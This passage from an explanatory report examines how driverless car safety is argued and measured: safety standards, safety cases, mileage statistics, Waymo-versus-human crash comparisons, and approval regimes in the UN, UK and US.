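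A driverless car can also respond cautiously by requesting confirmation from a human, but this can block roads when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the sudden rise in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

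## Standards, safety cases and evidence from the road

No safeguard catches every perception error, and a car that is too cautious blocks traffic. A developer therefore has to decide how many errors are acceptable and show that the car makes no more. Four standards describe how to do this, but none sets an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 covers failures in a car's electronics and software. Engineers list the possible failures, then score each resulting hazard for the severity of the harm (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (1 to 4) and how hard the harm is to avoid (1 to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, which has the strictest requirements. Sudden loss of braking on a city street scores 10 in a driverless car, partly because nobody inside can react. For level D, the standard recommends that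 random hardware faults cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours.

The second edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*, lists a draft of one part of the new edition. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL Solutions expected publication in 2027 at the earliest, with artificial intelligence among the new topics.

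ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger one, such as low sun, and sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. If they know a scenario is dangerous, they can redesign the car to handle it or keep the car away from it. They can only search for unknown dangerous scenarios and estimate how many remain. People crossing away from a crosswalk were a known scenario for Uber, while a pedestrian thrown into the taxi's lane by another car was probably an unknown one for Cruise.

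ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to machine learning in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must later review. It covers the choice of training data, the testing of the trained model and monitoring after release. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might specify how many night images the data must contain and how many of the people in them should wear dark clothes. The document doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

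UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover Level 2 driver assistance. The third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, still listed that edition as the latest in mid-2026. UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that a safety case should address. According to its scope note, its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

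The four standards overlap, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that two of them, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. It adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer document on the safety of automated driving.

### A safety case for stopping at night

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its driverless car stops for pedestrians at night. This is too vague to test, so the developer narrows it:

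*On lit streets, in dry weather and at up to 30 mph, the car stops before reaching any pedestrian who comes into view at least 26 metres ahead in its path.*

At 30 mph, a car that takes one second to start braking and then decelerates at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. Claiming that the car can stop within that distance means allowing one second for perception, planning and the brakes to respond. The developer splits this claim into smaller ones and collects evidence for each.

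| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors pick up adults and children in dark clothes at 26 metres or more | Track measurements under the weakest street lighting allowed |
| The software confirms the pedestrian within 0.6 seconds and keeps the track if the label changes | Labelled night recordings that were not used in training |
| It predicts a crossing wherever the person crosses | Recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks |
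| The brakes take hold within another 0.4 seconds and reach 7 m/s² | Brake tests and the ISO 26262 analysis |
| The car recognises rain, unlit streets and dirty sensors, and slows down | Tests with rain, switched-off lamps and covered lenses |

Each sub-claim has to be much stronger than the claim it supports. If each of the five sub-claims holds in 99 percent of encounters, together they guarantee a stop in only 95 percent, because the failures may all happen in different encounters.

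The assumption most likely to fail is that the pedestrians in the tests and recordings resemble those the car will meet. A test dummy usually moves upright, alone and at a steady speed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle. Let u be the share of encounters unlike anything in the tests. The overall chance of failure is then

p = (1 − u)·p_tested + u·p_untested

Suppose 2 percent of encounters involve kinds of pedestrian the developer has not tested (u), and the car fails in 0.1 percent of tested cases (p_tested) and 50 percent of untested ones (p_untested). The car then fails in 1.1 percent of all encounters. Making it ten times better at the tested cases lowers that figure only to 1.01 percent. Finding more kinds of pedestrian to test would help far more.

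The developer can check this assumption after release by counting the night encounters in which the car detected a pedestrian late, even if nobody was hurt. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators. The count is most useful if the developer decides beforehand how many late detections would disprove the claim.

Critics of safety cases object that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer can reduce this risk, but only with access to the evidence and permission to reject the case.

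### How many miles without a failure

Developers could instead let the car drive and count its crashes. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the US at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1.1, self-driving cars would need to drive 272 million miles without a fatal crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument well known in 2016.

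Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers depend on how the human crash rate is counted. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) left out freeways and counted each driver in a crash separately. It found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Counting each driver is right for comparison with a robotaxi fleet, because a crash between one of the fleet's cars and someone else's adds only one to the fleet's count. Counting vehicles gives a much higher rate than counting crashes. According to Waymo's web page *Safety Impact*, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

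A fatal crash during the count increases the number of miles needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |

These distances would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. The car would have to drive ten times as many miles to show that it is ten times better.

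Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the higher human rate, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence only if its cars had been in no more than one. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't list deaths separately. Injury crashes are much more common. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.49 per million miles, so two million miles without one would be enough to claim a lower rate with the same confidence.

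### Software changes, staged tests and simulation

The formula assumes the car stays the same throughout, but developers keep changing the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. The fleet therefore drove about 100 million miles in the next six months, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, a single software version would take 35 to 70 weeks to cover the distances in the table's top row. Within about three months, Waymo replaced the August 2025 release that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

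Strictly, the mileage count restarts with each software release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that researchers do the same for other safety technology. Pooling is a fair way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it is a weaker measure of the newest version. Most of the software usually stays the same between releases, so older miles still provide some evidence about the newest one, but a safety case would have to justify how much weight to give them.

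Staged tests reduce the mileage by concentrating on the dangerous moments. If scenario i occurs fᵢ times per mile and the car fails in a share pᵢ of cases, its overall failure rate is

r = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Suppose a pedestrian forces a hard stop at night once every 50,000 miles (an invented figure). By the same rule of three, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. That is less than one such failure per 50 million miles, and showing it on the road would take 150 million miles without one. But this calculation covers only scenarios that engineers have thought of, and it holds only if the staged encounters are as varied as real ones.

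A simulator can run millions of encounters overnight. More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct errors in the simulator itself. If simulated pedestrians in dark clothes are slightly easier to detect than real ones, a million runs will give a precise but wrong failure rate. Developers can stage some of the same encounters on a track to check the simulator, but even after 300 matching results, the two could still disagree in 1 percent of cases.

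Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about planning but weaker evidence about perception, unless the simulation also reproduces what the sensors would have recorded.

### Driverless and human crash rates

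Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Their comparison is a preprint, submitted to a journal in July 2026. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, about a quarter of which were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control.

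Companies have to report far smaller collisions than human drivers do, so the team read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. According to the federal records, police were involved in 16 percent of the "no" cases and 68 percent of the "yes" cases, which suggests the judgements were reasonably consistent.

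Waymo's researchers published their own comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third comparison, based on liability claims.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Human group | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | All drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% lower |
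| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | Injury crashes | Same | 81% lower |
| Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes that injured pedestrians | Local drivers, adjusted for area | 92% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | All insured drivers | 92% lower |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | Drivers of newer cars | 90% lower |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | Local drivers, adjusted for area | 82% lower |
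| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | Same | 95% lower |

The strongest part of this evidence is that different kinds of data agree. Waymo or its partners produced most of the evidence, but the IIHS team worked separately, although it relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and also found a large reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

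The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and it adds crashes that drivers never reported, which raises the rate by about half. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in the city, which is 90 percent below Waymo's benchmark but 47 percent below the IIHS one. Adjusting for location makes sense because dense streets are more dangerous, but much of the estimated advantage depends on it.

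Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment were 95 percent rarer than for human drivers.

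Jang's preprint covers every company that reports driverless crashes, including those that publish no mileage. Without mileage it can't give crash rates, so it compares the mix of crash types. For both single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share among driverless vehicles was less than 60 percent of the share among human drivers. A language model sorted the written accounts by crash type and was right in about 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. Its errors can't explain the result for single-vehicle crashes, but the result for turning crashes is less certain.

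Frequent braking for phantom objects should raise the rate of rear-end crashes, which Teoh and colleagues compared for Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human drivers, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Needless braking therefore probably doesn't cause more rear-end crashes overall, but the figures don't measure how often it happens.

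None of these comparisons settles the claim about pedestrians at night. The IIHS sample contains one driverless Waymo crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four. That result is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's larger data set has 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where 93 were expected, which is strong evidence of a lower rate overall, but Waymo doesn't separate day from night. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. This may be because robotaxis drive more at night, but nobody has published their mileage by lighting.

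Waymo's crash results don't apply to other companies or to driver assistance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other driverless operators don't publish their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A Level 2 car's crash record also depends on how well its driver pays attention.

### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still keep making the same mistake. Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes, and Waymo had 64. If a perception fault had caused five more, Waymo's rate would still have been 66 percent below the human rate. The 30 or so school bus violations reported by early 2026 don't affect the crash rate because none ended in a collision. These comparisons also exclude freeways, so they don't cover Waymo's errors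 around freeway roadworks.

The opposite mistake is to judge a fleet by its worst videos. A robotaxi that stops in a flood gets far more attention than the hundreds of injury crashes that didn't happen. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, argues in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a street-safety news site, considers the average human driver too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and add that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

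Crash rates are the best measure of whether replacing human drivers has reduced harm so far, but repeated failures also matter because they show that a particular part of the safety case is wrong. The company can often fix that part without giving up the overall benefit. Fewer crashes elsewhere also don't protect children boarding a school bus. Although Waymo's crash rate is low, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still lists the Austin school bus incident and the Santa Monica collision as open.

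Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish that a new release is safe enough, and that it uses its safety case to decide this before the release. It has published its method, but outsiders can't check the full argument and evidence for each release.

### Approval before the cars drive

Under type approval, the usual system in Europe, a government authority examines a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. The new United Nations regulation extends this to automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that they must also use credible simulation, track tests and road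 tests, and that the rules provide for monitoring after release. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The regulation adopted in the June 2026 vote will become Regulation 185 and take effect at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying UN agreement object. A notice dated 30 July gave them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026), and a country that objects doesn't have to apply the regulation. The United States isn't part of the agreement. For countries like the US that don't use type approval, the forum also adopted a parallel set of technical rules, which each country has to write into its own law.

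The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Under the act, the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how each one drives. The safety standard is that of "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in the crash comparisons. It is also harder to measure, because no database records the miles driven by careful drivers. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

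In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to drive without a safety driver and another from the CPUC to charge for rides. Cruise had both in August 2023. A week after the CPUC's approval, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations, according to Koopman. The permits didn't prevent the pedestrian crash that October, but they allowed the state to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks later.

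Approval in advance depends on evidence that the manufacturer largely produces itself. European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests, but researchers and regulators in the US exposed the cheating in 2015. A software update can also change a design after it has been approved. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology works.

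Others worry about delaying deployment. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument holds only if the early cars are already safer than human drivers, and a regulator would want evidence of that.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

Federal law lets US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no general test of whether a driverless car can perceive the road. A 2024 rule will require automatic emergency braking to work for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, but its tests cover only a few staged encounters with dummies. The requirement was originally due to take effect in September 2029.

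On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable standards. The same day, NHTSA opened a query into the data behind that certification and whether Tesla had treated some of the standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Under type approval, an authority would have asked these questions before the first ride. But even full answers would show little about the car's perception, because the standards don't test it.

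NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find problems after cars are on the road. This approach lets companies release improvements quickly, and it can catch failures that no approval test included. Its main weakness is that people on public roads are exposed to a failure before the agency finds it. The agency also needs evidence of a defect before it can force a recall. Its inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare had run for two years by late 2026 without leading to a recall.

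The crash reports are also hard to use. Teoh and colleagues found that the older data contained reports of trivial damage, duplicate records and accounts that companies had fully redacted. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of trivial damage, which addresses the first problem. Jang found that Waymo and Cruise described driverless operation differently, so selecting crashes with no operator yields almost only Waymo's. Jang also found that counting towed vehicles is a misleading measure of severity, because operators often tow a robotaxi that can't restart itself. In 791 crashes, only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

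IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make companies report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately, and to forbid them from blacking out the whole account of a crash. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every operator. Those changes wouldn't reveal a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, because the reporting order covers only crashes.
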